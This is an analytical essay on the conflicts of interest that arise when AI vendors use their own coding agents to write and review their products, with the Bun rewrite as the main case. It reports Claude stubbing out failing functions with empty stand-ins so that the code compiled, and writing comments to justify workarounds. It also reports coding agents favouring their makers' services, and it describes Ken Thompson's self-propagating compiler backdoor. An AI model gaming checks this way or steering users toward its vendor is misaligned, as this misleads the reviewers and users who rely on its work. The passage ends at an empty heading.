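# Conflicts of interest when an AI company's own model writes the software it sells

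## What the conflict is and when it arises

A conflict of interest arises when a secondary interest, such as money, risks distorting a judgment that should serve a primary one, such as a patient's health. Medicine, law and accounting have detailed rules about such conflicts, but the case here is newer. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI sell coding agents, which are AI models set up to read, write, run and change code over many steps with little human input. These companies now also use the agents to write much of their own software, including the coding tools they sell. Such a company (a vendor, from here on) earns money when people trust its model's code. It also decides whether that code is fit to ship and later tells the public how the work turned out.

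Much of the argument in 2026 has been about Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside the web browser. Anthropic bought Bun in late 2025, and by May 2026 Anthropic's model, Claude, had rewritten it in a different programming language. It is debatable whether such an arrangement involves a conflict of interest, and the answer depends partly on what role each party plays in changing the code.

### How a change reaches users

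Suppose a program crashes whenever a file name contains an accented letter, and somebody writes a fix. The author submits it as a pull request, a set of proposed changes shown line by line against the existing code. A reviewer, traditionally a colleague, reads it for mistakes while a server runs the project's automated tests, small programs that check whether the software still behaves as it should. If the tests pass and someone with authority approves the change, that person merges it into the main body of code. The team later bundles the merged changes into a release, which users install. If the fix breaks something else, somebody has to find out why and, if the damage is serious enough, write an incident report explaining the failure to users.

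Most of these steps give one person a chance to catch what another missed. That works best when the people overlook different things and have different incentives.

An AI vendor can hold every position in this chain, and its model can hold several. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, gives an unusually detailed account of this. By then, Claude wrote most of the code the company merged. An automated Claude reviewer checks proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before they can merge. When Anthropic measures how often its coding agent succeeds at what engineers asked of it, a Claude judge decides what counts as success. When an upgrade made tens of thousands of training jobs crash, an engineer gave the problem to Claude, which took about two hours to trace it to one debugging setting and check that a fix worked. That failure was internal, but diagnosing a failure in a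 customer's product is the same kind of work.

Anthropic's policy leaves approval to people. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026), the company's March announcement of a commercial version of the reviewer, says that the tool does not approve pull requests and that approval is "still a human call". The product's documentation, *Code Review*, likewise says that findings neither approve nor block a change. How much human approval adds depends on how closely the person reads the change. The same announcement calls code review a bottleneck and reports customers' complaint that many pull requests are only skimmed. An engineer with more changes than time to review them will probably rely on the automated comments, which come from the same family of models that wrote the change.

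The automated reviewer seems useful. Anthropic found that the share of its pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%, and that a Claude review of every change would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service. But Anthropic says its engineers wrote the code behind those incidents, so the second result is stronger evidence of how well Claude reviews human code than of how well it reviews its own.

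### Primary and secondary interests

The standard definition of a conflict of interest comes from medicine. Dennis Thompson, a political theorist at Harvard, set it out in a New England Journal of Medicine article, *Understanding financial conflicts of interest* (1993). He defined it as a set of conditions in which professional judgment about a primary interest "tends to be unduly influenced by a secondary interest". The primary interest is whatever the professional's work exists to serve, such as a patient's welfare or the validity of research. In 2009 a committee of the Institute of Medicine, then part of the US National Academies, adopted a similar definition that replaced Thompson's tendency with a risk. The committee explains its reasoning in the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*.

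For a vendor, the primary interest is that the software works and does not harm the people who run it. The secondary interests are revenue from the coding agent and the reputation of the model. Both are legitimate, as the committee considered most secondary interests to be. It thought that rules focus on money because money is easier to count, not because it is more corrupting than, say, the wish for recognition. This seems relevant to AI companies, where an engineer who has spent years on a model may want it to succeed for reasons unrelated to the share price.

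By this definition, a conflict exists whether or not anyone gives in to it. Saying that Anthropic has one is a judgment about its situation, not an accusation that anyone there shipped bad code. If a reviewer did approve a dangerous change to protect sales, Thompson (2009), in *The Challenge of Conflict of Interest in Medicine*, would call that "the victory of the wrong interest", which is different from a conflict of interest and worse.

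Some hard choices involve no conflict of interest. A team deciding whether to release a security fix today or test it for another week is weighing two things it owes to users. The committee called this a conflict of obligation. A conflict of interest arises when the vendor has its own reason to prefer one answer, for instance because it wants to present the fix as its model's work at a product launch.

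Testing code only partly removes the need to consider who wrote it. Engineers may feel that software is different because code can be run and tested, but doctors have also asked to be judged on their decisions. The committee replied that many of the people affected cannot judge those decisions, and that those who can may manage it only after the damage is done. The first point is weaker for software than for medicine, since strangers can download an open-source project and run their own checks. The second applies better to software, because outsiders often look only after the merge, and a change can be too large for even a willing reader to check. Many decisions about code are also close calls, with plausible reasons on both sides, and a user has to take somebody's word.

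Conflicts of interest vary in severity, which Thompson, in a 2009 article, tied to how likely undue influence is and how much harm it could do. A bigger gain, a longer and closer relationship and more discretion all raise the likelihood, so he regarded a lab technician's conflict as generally milder than a principal investigator's. Harm depends on what is at stake, how far the consequences spread and whether anyone can hold the decision-maker to account. By these measures, a vendor has a negligible conflict when its model corrects a spelling mistake in a manual and a serious one when its model redesigns software that thousands of other programs depend on.

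Review lowers the severity of a conflict only if the reviewers are "genuinely independent and effective", in Thompson's words. This is hard for a company to arrange internally. When a single doctor has a stake in a drug, the hospital can usually find a reviewer who gains nothing from it. The Institute of Medicine's *Institutional Conflicts of Interest* (2009) observes that when the hospital itself has the stake, the officials who would review it may also benefit. A vendor's conflict is also institutional, so assigning the pull request to a different team leaves the conflict unchanged.

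Accountants also recognize a danger that doesn't depend on money. Their international ethics code (IESBA, 2025) calls it a self-review threat, the risk that an accountant will not properly evaluate earlier work that the current task relies on, whether that work was their own or a colleague's in the same organization. A lab with nothing to sell would still face a similar threat whenever a model reviewed its own code, so removing the commercial motive would not by itself make the review sound.

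### Does common ownership remove the conflict?

The blog post *Opinion on Bun's RIIR* (2026) is hostile to Bun's rewrite in a new programming language, Rust (RIIR stands for "rewrite it in Rust"). Yet it puts "conflict of interest" in quotation marks and says Bun's case is not really one, since Anthropic had bought Bun five months earlier.

The post stops there, but the rest of the argument is easy to fill in. If Bun had been an independent company and its managers had taken money from Anthropic to adopt Claude, they would have been betraying Bun's owners. Since the purchase, Anthropic has owned both Claude and Bun, so there are no separate owners to betray.

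Michael Davis's *Commentary on "Taking a Position of Influence"*, an essay on engineering ethics, allows that an engineer with a conflict may sometimes proceed if the employer or client gives informed consent. Once informed, the employer can replace the engineer or accept the risk. As Bun's owner, Anthropic can accept the risk of having Claude write Bun. But it can consent only for itself, and other people also rely on its judgment.

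Users are the largest group. Under the software engineering code of ethics of the IEEE Computer Society and the Association for Computing Machinery, engineers should approve software only if they have a well-founded belief that it is safe and passes appropriate tests, and they should temper their employer's interests with the public good. Gotterbarn, Miller and Rogerson explain in *Computer Society and ACM Approve Software Engineering Code of Ethics* that an earlier draft listed the product first among its principles, while the final version lists the public first. The code is not law, and many programmers have never read it, but it fairly describes what people assume when they install an update.

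The blogger wrote that the trust and goodwill toward Bun were mostly gone and planned to stay on the last version from before the acquisition. Soon after the purchase, Bun added support for driving text terminals. The blogger could not imagine an ordinary web application needing this feature and took it to be there for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. That is a guess about motive, and the feature may be harmless. But users of a jointly owned product now have to make such guesses, and sustaining public confidence is one of the two purposes the Institute of Medicine's committee gave for conflict-of-interest rules.

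Outside contributors have a weaker claim. Open-source projects accept pull requests from people who do not work for the owner, and the owner's staff decide which to merge. If the owner's coding agent also submits changes, volunteers compete with the owner's product for the staff's attention and approval. Davis discusses a similar case, in which an engineering professor is invited to join a committee that awards research money the professor is also applying for. "We all tend to favor our own work," he writes, but he adds that a person may equally overcorrect and be too soft on rivals, so nobody, including the professor, can know whose interest the judgment will serve. A company that owns a project may turn down any contribution it likes. Contributors can expect the fair hearing that an open invitation implies, but perhaps not much more.

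Customers who rely on a safety report have a much stronger claim to impartial checking. AI companies publish system cards, which report their tests of a new model, and a hospital or bank may use one to decide whether to adopt the model. The customer usually cannot repeat the tests. If the vendor's model helped write or grade them, the customer depends on the vendor to have checked the model's work impartially, regardless of who owns what.

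Investors are in a similar position when a company describes how much of its work its model can do. In accounting, an employee's responsibilities already extend beyond the employer. IESBA recognizes that investors, creditors and the general public may rely on the work of accountants employed by a business, and holds that the legal form of an accountant's relationship with the business does not affect the accountant's ethical responsibilities.

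So the purchase settled the question of loyalty to Bun's owner, but it left the other problems unresolved and may have made them worse. If an independent Bun had found Claude's code disappointing, it could have dropped the tool and told everyone why, with little harm to itself. As a subsidiary of Anthropic, Bun would embarrass its parent company by doing the same.

Combining roles in one firm can even create a conflict that separate firms would not have. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) examines vendors that sell application makers access to their models and then launch rival applications. It identifies an inherent conflict of interest, because the vendor can degrade or cut off its rivals' access. Anthropic cut off one startup with a coding product in 2025, when OpenAI was about to buy it. This is a looser use of the term, since a supplier does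 not ordinarily owe its competitors an impartial judgment. If any clash of commercial interests counted, every sale would be a conflict of interest and the term would be useless. Under the stricter definition, the blogger's objection holds in some cases. There is no meaningful conflict when Claude writes a script that only Anthropic will ever run and nobody outside the company relies on the result or on claims about it.

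### Dogfooding and self-compiling compilers

Companies have used their own products, and programs have helped to build themselves, for decades. It is reasonable to ask what is new.

Programmers call it dogfooding when a company uses its own product in its daily work. The practice mostly deserves its good reputation, because staff find bugs before customers do and the company has a reason to fix defects it has to live with. Anthropic ran Code Review on its own pull requests for months before selling it, then cited this internal use when promoting the tool. In the announcement, Anthropic says that it runs the tool on nearly every pull request and that less than 1% of the findings are marked incorrect. That figure covers false alarms but not missed bugs, which a buyer would want to know about at least as much, and it is based on responses from engineers who work for the seller.

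All of that could be true of any product a company uses itself. But unlike a word processor, a coding model is also used to judge its own work, with one session writing the product and another commenting on whether it is ready. Its mistakes also reach more people. When Claude writes part of Bun, everyone who runs Bun gets the result, including people who never chose to use Claude.

Compilers come closer. A compiler translates source code, which people can read, into a binary, the machine instructions that a computer runs. Programmers often write a compiler in the very language it translates and use the current version to build the next one. The C compiler is a standard example, and it is also where Ken Thompson, in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), found a reason to worry. (This is the co-creator of the Unix operating system, not the Thompson of the definition.)

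He began with a harmless example, the backslash and letter v that C programmers write for the vertical tab. For the compiler to accept this notation, somebody has to put the character's number, 11, into the compiler's source and build a new binary. After that, they can delete the number and define the notation in terms of itself. The binary already contains the number and passes it on to every later build, though the source no longer shows where the number came from.

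Thompson then used the same technique for an attack. He altered the compiler so that whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it inserted a back door that accepted a password he knew. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have noticed this, so he added a second alteration that detected when the compiler was compiling itself and inserted both alterations into the new copy. Once he had installed the altered binary, he could remove both alterations from the source. A reviewer could then read all of the source, find nothing wrong and rebuild the compiler from it, but the new compiler would still be compromised. Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself" and suggested that it might matter more to trust the people who wrote the software.

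*Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2010) develops a remedy from an idea that Henry Spencer posted in 1998. It tests a suspect compiler, A, with source s, by using a second compiler, T, of unrelated origin. First, T compiles s. The resulting binary will usually differ from A because T translates code differently, but if T has no part in the attack, the binary should behave as s prescribes. That binary then compiles s again. If A has not been compromised, it is also the product of s translated by the rules in s, so the second binary should match A bit for bit. If c(s, X) is the result of compiling s with compiler X, the test is whether c(s, c(s, T)) = A. Given a few assumptions about the build, a match means that the source accurately describes the binary, and people can again learn about the compiler by reading its source. T may be slow, or even malicious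 in other ways, as long as that does not affect this result.

Wheeler first has the tester confirm that A can reproduce itself, c(s, A) = A. This is only a control, because Thompson's rigged compiler would also pass it.

A model that reviews its own code is in roughly the position of a compiler that reproduces itself. If the review agrees with the code, that shows consistency, but a flaw common to both steps survives, whether it comes from sabotage or an ordinary blind spot. An unrelated checker is the natural response here too, but Wheeler's test only partly applies. It works because the same compiler, given the same source, can produce the same bytes every time, and because the source already settles what the program must do. A coding agent has to make choices that nobody has settled, such as which library to use, how to handle an error, and whether to preserve an odd behavior that some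 users depend on. On Dennis Thompson's account, this discretion makes a conflict more severe. Two unrelated models given the same request will usually write two different programs, and both may be fine. A second model from another company can still find bugs that the first one missed, and its objections are worth checking, but there is no reference copy that the code should match.

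## Why a vendor might ship its model's code too readily, and what holds it back

A vendor has no reference copy to compare its model's code against, so it has to decide when the code is good enough to merge. Every software company makes such decisions without having found every defect, and waiting keeps the improvement from users. A vendor of coding agents has extra reasons to merge and a few extra reasons to be careful.

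### What a vendor gains by merging

A successful change can help sell the tool that wrote it. In June 2026 Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, told a conference that Bun's founder, Jarred Sumner, had rewritten Bun in six days, a job estimated to take a human team a year. Cherny advised customers alarmed by their AI bills to compare the cost of Claude Code with that of an engineer. Bun was his leading example, according to *The head of Claude Code hasn't 'written a line of code'* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Lichtenberg cautions that other companies should be wary of planning around this result, because Sumner created Bun and knows it better than anyone.

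Claude Code switched to the rewritten Bun on June 17, about a week after that talk. A vendor can therefore advertise the code before most users have run it, while a serious defect may take months to appear. Anyone who wants to announce a success has a reason to merge now and deal with problems later.

The vendor's engineers also use the model almost for free. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, points out that Anthropic's staff do not pay for their tokens, the units of text by which vendors bill, and that the tokens for the Bun rewrite would have cost about $165,000 at list price. Angelo (2026), in *Microsoft reports are exposing AI's real cost problem*, recounts that Uber spent its entire 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months. A customer facing that kind of bill will ask whether a rewrite is worth attempting. Anthropic still has to supply the computing power, but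 its engineers can request more and larger changes without being billed, and the time available for reviewing them does not grow to match. However, the low cost also makes failed experiments easier to discard, because nobody has to merge the code to justify the expense.

Pressure for speed can also lead a vendor to ship its model's code too readily. Cherny presented Anthropic's automated review as a remedy for the slowest step left once Claude was writing the code. Vendors will tend to try to speed up whichever check is slowest, but some checks are slow because they are thorough.

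The usual measures of success add to the pressure. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) estimates that Microsoft engineers who began using Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI in January 2026 merged about 24% more pull requests than they would have otherwise, based on a comparison with colleagues who had never used either tool. This measure counts a hasty merge the same as a careful one. The researchers acknowledge that they may have missed harm to quality, such as added complexity, and call quality the pressing open question.

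Finally, the vendor can use bugs to improve its coding agent. Any company can learn about a fault in its product from a bug report, but the vendor may also discover a weakness in its agent, correct it, and sell the improved agent to everyone. Since users bear much of the burden of finding bugs and the vendor keeps much of what is learned, it has some reason to release code early and to have its staff use its own tool.

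### In-house tools at Amazon and Microsoft

Amazon sells a coding agent called Kiro. In November 2025, two senior executives told staff in a memo that Kiro was now the recommended tool and that the company did not plan to support more third-party tools. They asked engineers for help, writing that "we use your feedback to aggressively improve" the products. Amazon confirmed the memo to Reuters (*Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors', memo shows*, 2025). A month before the memo, after an assessment of about six months, Amazon had marked OpenAI's Codex "Do Not Use". It briefly gave Claude Code the same label, then withdrew it after a reporter asked.

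Amazon also set a target for 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week, according to a Financial Times report relayed in TelecomLive's *Amazon wants 80% of its developers to use AI for coding*. Asia Business Daily's *Amazon Encourages Use of In-house AI Tool 'Kiro'* reports that the company told the press it shares information on AI adoption during review cycles, and described this as a way to support employees. An engineer who thinks a manager is tracking AI use has a reason to accept a mediocre change from the agent instead of discarding it and writing the fix by hand, even though a weekly target doesn't oblige anyone to merge bad code. An engineer who may use only one tool will also find it harder to show that another would have done better.

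Many of the engineers objected. About 1,500 employees endorsed adopting Claude Code in an internal forum thread, according to a Business Insider report summarized in Slashdot's *Amazon Engineers Want Claude Code*. Some found it awkward to sell Claude Code to Amazon's cloud customers when they could not use it for production work themselves. Orosz (2026), in *The Pulse*, and other writers reported that Amazon gave way in May 2026 and opened both Claude Code and Codex to staff. Amazon maintained that its teams were still primarily using Kiro and put the share of engineers using it at 83%, according to Tangermann's *Amazon Pushed Its Employees to Use Its In-House AI Coding Tool*. Because Amazon had spent months encouraging engineers to use Kiro, that figure is weak evidence of which tool they would have chosen.

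Microsoft owns GitHub, which sells Copilot, but from late 2025 it let many of its engineers use Claude Code. Shortly after the end of April 2026, it told most of them that their Claude Code licenses would end in about a month and that they should move to Copilot CLI. Murphy-Hill and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, confirm this. Windows Central's *Microsoft cancels Claude Code licenses, shifting developers to GitHub Copilot CLI* quotes an executive's explanation that Copilot CLI was "a product we can help shape directly with GitHub". The article also suggests that Microsoft wanted to cut costs, with its financial year about to end.

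The switch may have been a good engineering decision. Murphy-Hill and colleagues compared each engineer's weeks with and without a tool and found 24.9% more merged pull requests in weeks with Copilot CLI and 11.4% more in weeks with Claude Code. This surprised them because developers elsewhere generally preferred Claude Code. They suggest that engineers may have used the two tools for different tasks, or that Copilot CLI fits Microsoft's way of working better. A count of pull requests also favors a tool that splits work into smaller pieces. The researchers disclose that their employer sells one of the two products and that they used GitHub Copilot, running mostly Claude models, to draft the paper and write the analysis code. They deserve credit for disclosing this, but a similar result from a company that sells neither tool would be more convincing.

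Both companies had more commercial interest in the tool than in the model, since Kiro also relies largely on Anthropic's models. A company that makes its own model has more to lose by switching, because using a rival's model would amount to admitting a weakness in its main product. The rival might also refuse to let it use the model to write or check its code. Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use Claude to build competing products, and in August 2025 it cut off OpenAI, which had been comparing Claude's coding with that of its own models before launching GPT-5, as Brookings describes.

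### What a vendor loses when the code fails

The most direct restraint is that vendors run much of this code themselves. When Anthropic announced the purchase of Bun in December 2025, it also disclosed that Claude Code had reached $1 billion in run-rate revenue (a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve). Bun had no revenue, but Anthropic distributes Claude Code as a Bun program, so, as Bun's announcement put it, "If Bun breaks, Claude Code breaks." Some of the incentives predate the purchase, since Bun's team had already been prioritizing the Claude Code team's requests for months, and a Claude Code bot had become the account with the most merged pull requests in the project.

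Anthropic shipped Bun's new Rust code in its main coding product, Claude Code, which it probably would not have done if it expected disaster. In July 2026 Willison searched an installed copy of Claude Code and found the names of 563 Rust source files and a Bun version number, 1.4.0, newer than any regular release on Bun's public page. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that Claude Code started 10% faster on Linux and that otherwise "barely anyone noticed" the change.

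The protection is uneven, though. Bun also includes software for connecting to databases such as PostgreSQL and MySQL, which a coding tool that runs in a terminal probably doesn't use much. A defect there could corrupt an online shop's orders while Claude Code kept working. Also, most of the machines running Claude Code belong to customers, who took on part of the risk when they installed the update.

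OpenAI made a similar move in March, when it announced that it would buy Astral, subject to regulatory approval, and bring its staff into the Codex team (OpenAI, 2026). Astral makes free tools for the programming language Python, which by its own count are downloaded hundreds of millions of times a month. Its tool uv manages the outside packages that a program needs, while Ruff and ty check code for mistakes. If OpenAI's agents depend on these tools, the company has good reason to keep them working. But programmers will also use Ruff and ty to check code that Codex wrote, so OpenAI would own some of the tools used to check its own model's work. Both companies promise to keep the tools open source, which should let outsiders notice if a check became more lenient.

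A public failure can also damage the reputation of the vendor's main product. Buyers of coding tools are mostly programmers, who can easily spot faults and are quick to write about them. Orosz reports that many of them were upset with Anthropic in spring 2026 because its model seemed "dumber" and the company removed Claude Code from some paid accounts. Cherny has called Claude Code "100% written by Claude Code", so if it fails badly, customers will probably blame Claude's work.

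Unhappy customers can leave. Brookings notes that the leading models are similar enough for application makers to switch between them, and that Chinese open models are a cheaper alternative. The choice is still narrow, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together had almost 90% of the enterprise market at the end of 2025. No one seems to have published a count of customers who left a coding tool after a bad release, so how much the risk of losing customers restrains vendors is largely guesswork.

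### Whether coding agents favor their maker's services

A customer has a harder time leaving a vendor when their software depends on the vendor's other services, and a coding agent often chooses which services to use. *The Invisible Hand* (2025), an early study by Xiaoyu Zhang and colleagues, found that models strongly preferred certain providers, such as Google, and sometimes replaced a service in a user's existing code with one from a preferred provider. The study did not test whether models preferred their own makers' services.

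In *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026) tested whether models favor cloud services in which their makers have a stake. They wrote 20 programming scenarios, such as storing files or transcribing speech, for which several cloud companies sell comparable services. They tested ten models from companies with a stake in one of those clouds and three controls, from DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI. For each of the ten, they measured how often it chose services from the cloud its maker had a stake in, then subtracted how often the controls chose those same services. Without the subtraction, a model that picked Amazon's storage because it is popular would look biased toward Amazon.

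When the models answered a prompt, six of the ten favored their own side by a statistically significant margin. The largest gap was 18.8 percentage points, for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. When seven of the models then worked as agents building ten-file projects, all seven leaned toward their own side, and the gap for Gemini 2.5 Flash grew to 39.2 points.

Working as an agent seems to affect which vendor a model chooses. Google made up 79.0% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's choices when it wrote ten files step by step with tools, but 43.2% when it wrote the same files in a single reply. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini changed little. Early choices also tended to persist. When Gemini 2.5 Flash chose Google in the first file, Google made up 90.3% of its choices in later files that did largely unrelated jobs.

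Catal and colleagues warn against reading these results as evidence of intent. A model may have the most information about its maker's services because its training data included more of their documentation. The researchers tested no Anthropic models, and they grouped OpenAI's models with Microsoft because of the two companies' partnership.

*The Quiet Bundling*, a blog post, describes a separate set of experiments in which researchers gave Claude Code and Codex 25 Python tasks each. The tasks required calling an AI model but left the choice of supplier open. Claude Code chose Anthropic more than 80% of the time, and Codex chose OpenAI almost always. The researchers then gave each agent invented benchmark figures showing that the rival's service was better. Codex mostly switched, but Claude Code stayed with Anthropic in 88% of runs.

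They next ran the same Claude model without Claude Code, the program that supplies it with instructions and tools. The model chose Anthropic in only 22% of runs, and in 16% when told that the rival was better. Claude Code includes a description of a skill for using Anthropic's services, and the model cited this description in its reasoning. The description contains no instruction to prefer Anthropic, so the effect may be accidental. Still, most of the preference came from Claude Code, which Anthropic built and could change.

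The agents also favored their makers when asked to appoint an AI judge for matters such as contract disputes. When the prompt recommended a competitor, Claude Code still named Claude in 92% of runs, while the model alone did so in 7%. But neither agent showed a meaningful tendency to grade code higher when it was labeled as coming from the agent's own company.

These preferences affect the decision to merge only indirectly. If a customer would have to replace the vendor's services throughout its software to leave, the vendor risks less by disappointing that customer.

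### A simple model of the decision to ship

A small calculation can show how these incentives and restraints combine. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented. Suppose a change brings an ordinary benefit B, such as faster software, and an advertising value M. With probability p it contains a serious defect that causes a total loss L, of which the vendor bears a share s and users bear the rest. If the code fails, there is a chance d that people trace the failure to the AI, in which case the vendor also suffers a reputational loss R. The vendor gains by shipping if B + M is greater than p(sL + dR), so it ships whenever p is below

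p* = (B + M) / (sL + dR)

Let B be 10 and L be 200 throughout.

| Situation | M | s | R | d | Limit p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bears the whole loss, no publicity | 0 | 1 | 0 | – | 5% |
| Gains publicity | 5 | 1 | 0 | – | 7.5% |
| Bears half the loss | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | – | 10% |
| Gains publicity and bears half the loss | 5 | 0.5 | 0 | – | 15% |
| The same, with a reputation at stake and failures always traced | 5 | 0.5 | 200 | 1 | 5% |
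| The same, with one failure in four traced | 5 | 0.5 | 200 | 0.25 | 10% |

The first row, used as the standard for comparison, shows a decision-maker who counts everyone's losses and gets nothing from publicity. The vendor in the fourth row would accept three times as much risk. If a change has a 10% chance of a serious defect, the expected loss to everyone is 20, twice the ordinary benefit, so the first decision-maker would hold it back. The vendor would ship it because it expects to lose only 10 and gain 15.

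The other incentives fit into the same formula. Pressure for speed makes B look larger, and useful bug reports reduce the vendor's loss from a failure. If the vendor runs the code itself, s rises. If customers find it hard to leave, R falls. Near-free use of the model does not change the limit, but it means the vendor applies that limit to more changes.

Reputation can also make a vendor too cautious. If R is 400 and people always trace failures to the AI, the limit drops to 3%, and the vendor will hold back some worthwhile changes. If they trace only one in four, the limit is 7.5%. In general, the vendor ships too readily when dR is less than L(1 − s + M/B), which is 200 in this example. So if R is below 200, the vendor ships too readily even if people trace every failure, while above 200 it may be too ready or too cautious, depending on how often people trace failures to the AI.

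Failures are often easier to trace when the change was publicized. A vendor that advertises a rewrite as its model's work can hardly blame something else if the rewrite fails, so the most publicized changes may get the most care. Routine changes are more worrying because the vendor can advertise the total amount of code its model writes, while outsiders cannot tell which of thousands of small changes caused a crash. If M is only 1 for such a change and d is 0.1, with R still at 200, the limit is about 9%, compared with 5% for the advertised change whose failure everyone would trace. The vendor also has some control over d, because it decides which changes to label as AI-written and usually investigates its own failures.

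## The rewrite of Bun by Claude

The rewrite of Bun was publicized, which gives a vendor more to gain from success and more to lose from a visible failure. Anthropic also depended on the result. Claude Code had adopted Bun in July 2025, five months before Anthropic bought it (Willison, 2025, *Anthropic acquires Bun*). When Anthropic announced the deal that December, it promised Claude Code's users faster performance and better stability.

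Stability was Bun's weak point. A program has to return each piece of memory it takes from the computer exactly once. Failing to return memory is called a leak, and it makes the program's memory use grow until something fails. If the program returns a piece too early and then uses it again, it may crash or corrupt data. JavaScript frees memory automatically, but Zig, the language Bun was written in, leaves that to the programmer. Bun has to combine the two. Sumner does not blame Zig, but calls this combination a major source of Bun's stability problems, mostly small leaks and occasionally crashes. Rust's compiler rejects many of these memory mistakes.

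Sumner thought that translating Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig by hand would take three engineers about a year, during which they could not fix or add anything else. He had planned to keep the Zig code and impose stricter coding practices on it, though he did not look forward to that. Instead he set aside a week to see whether a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, a new model from his employer, Anthropic, could do the translation. The rewrite was therefore both a repair to Bun and a test of his employer's unreleased product.

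### From experiment to merge

Programmers noticed the experimental code in Bun's public repository and began to argue about it. heise's *AI Porting* reports that on May 5 Sumner told them they were overreacting and that "there's a very high chance all this code gets thrown out completely". On May 14 he merged the code, adding 1,009,272 lines.

The remark was probably sincere. The code did not work on May 5, and in the first hour of May 6 the compiler still listed about 16,000 errors. Sumner says he decided a few days into the work to merge the code, when much of the test suite began to pass and he saw how closely the Rust matched the Zig. Still, the code became the official version nine days after people who relied on Bun heard that it would probably be thrown away. The same person ran the trial, judged its result and merged the code, which is the kind of overlap that rules on approving code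 try to prevent.

Most users did not receive the rewritten code when it was merged. Sumner writes that he was confident enough to commit to the rewrite but not yet to release it.

### How Claude wrote and reviewed the code

Sumner first talked with Claude for about three hours about how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the conversation into a guide. In other sessions, Claude worked out how long each piece of data in the program needed to stay in memory and recorded the answers in a second document. Claude reviewed both documents, and Sumner read them over. He tried the method on three files before applying it to all 1,448.

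For each piece of work, one session of Claude wrote the code. Two other sessions then reviewed the change without seeing the first session's reasoning. Their instructions were to assume that the code was wrong and find out how. A fourth session applied the corrections before the change entered the working copy. Sumner says the reviewers saw only the change, but during the translation they also had to compare each new file with the Zig original and the two guides. The same loop later dealt with compiler errors and failing tests.

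His reason for splitting the roles is close to the definition of a conflict of interest. He writes that authors want to merge their code, which can bias them toward shipping too early. He thinks "Claude is the same way", so the session that wrote a change never reviewed it.

The reviewers caught real bugs. In one case, Bun called a library to close a connection to another program. The library closes the connection a moment later, but the new Rust code freed the connection's memory immediately, so the library would have used the memory after it was freed and then freed it again. The code compiled and looked reasonable. A reviewer spotted the problem, and the fix kept the memory allocated until the library had finished.

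At the peak, about 64 sessions ran at once and produced around 1,300 lines a minute. At first, sessions undid one another's unsaved work, until Sumner had Claude add a rule against the commands responsible. A more worrying problem was that when Sumner asked for code that compiled, Claude replaced some of the functions that had errors with empty stand-ins, which compile but do nothing. It also began writing long comments to justify its workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the behavior stopped within a few hours.

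This episode is evidence both for and against the procedure. Sumner was watching closely enough to notice the workarounds, and a single change to the instructions corrected thousands of later decisions. But he had to add the rule himself, which suggests that the reviewing sessions had been letting the workarounds through. He gives no figure for how many bugs the reviewers caught or missed, so the case can't settle what experiments on same-model review try to measure.

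### Tests, the compiler and Sumner's own reading

Three other checks did not rely on Claude's opinion of the code. The most important was Bun's existing test suite. Its tests were in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, so they could run against both the Zig and Rust versions. On Linux the suite made 1,386,826 assertions, each checking that a result was correct. When the team first ran the suite on its test servers, 972 of roughly 4,200 test files failed. Two days later, 23 failed. Before merging, Sumner waited for everything to pass on all six combinations of operating system and processor. He also confirmed that the tests were actually running.

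Sumner reports that nobody skipped or deleted a test. Commenters on Bun's public GitHub repository complained that some old tests had been changed so that the Rust version would pass, which heise also mentions. Both can be true, and changing a test doesn't always weaken it. For example, one test fed Bun a file with 25,000 levels of nesting and expected an error. The Rust version needed less memory for each level, so it read the file and failed the test. Rewriting a test like that is sensible, but an outsider has to look at each altered test to know whether the change was justified.

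The Rust compiler checks strictly for the mistakes it covers, and Anthropic has no influence over whether it accepts a given line. However, Rust lets programmers mark blocks of code as "unsafe", which allows them to use memory in ways the compiler cannot verify. In July, Bun's Rust code contained about 13,000 uses of the keyword, covering some 27,000 of 780,000 lines, or about 4%. Sumner says that 78% of the blocks are a single line, typically a call into one of the C or C++ libraries that Bun includes, and he expects the number to fall. Critics are right that unsafe code weakens the promise of memory safety, because one bad unsafe line can corrupt data that safe code relies on. But the Zig version did not separate safe code from unsafe code, so a reader looking for dangerous lines now has far fewer to search.

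Sumner says he checked that the reviewing sessions were catching discrepancies and compared "a lot of the code" side by side with the Zig original. He doesn't say how much, but it cannot have been most of it. To read a million lines in 11 days, he would have had to read about 127 a minute for 12 hours a day, while also running the project.

### Checks after the merge

By early July, Bun's team had put the code through 11 rounds of review by Claude Code Security, Anthropic's own security product, and had addressed the findings. One Anthropic product was therefore checking another's work. Sumner does not report how many findings there were or how serious they were, so the number of rounds does not show whether the product kept finding important flaws or had long since stopped finding them.

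The team also expanded its fuzzing, which feeds software huge numbers of odd inputs to see what breaks. By July the fuzzer had run Bun's parsers, which read files such as JavaScript and CSS, 100 billion times, leading to about 15 pull requests. Claude writes the fix for each bug and people review it. The fuzzer finds bugs by running the code, so finding them does not depend on Claude noticing them when it reads the code.

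*Bun 1.4* (jarred, ciro and colleagues, 2026), the August release notes, describes a further check. A Claude Code session continuously gave the same inputs to the new Bun, the last Zig version and Node.js (the older program that Bun aims to replace) and looked for differences in their output. Claude chose the inputs, but it compared the new Bun with software it had not translated. Those two programs are about as close to a reference copy as a project like Bun can get, though the new Bun sometimes differs from both on purpose.

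### Regressions and gains

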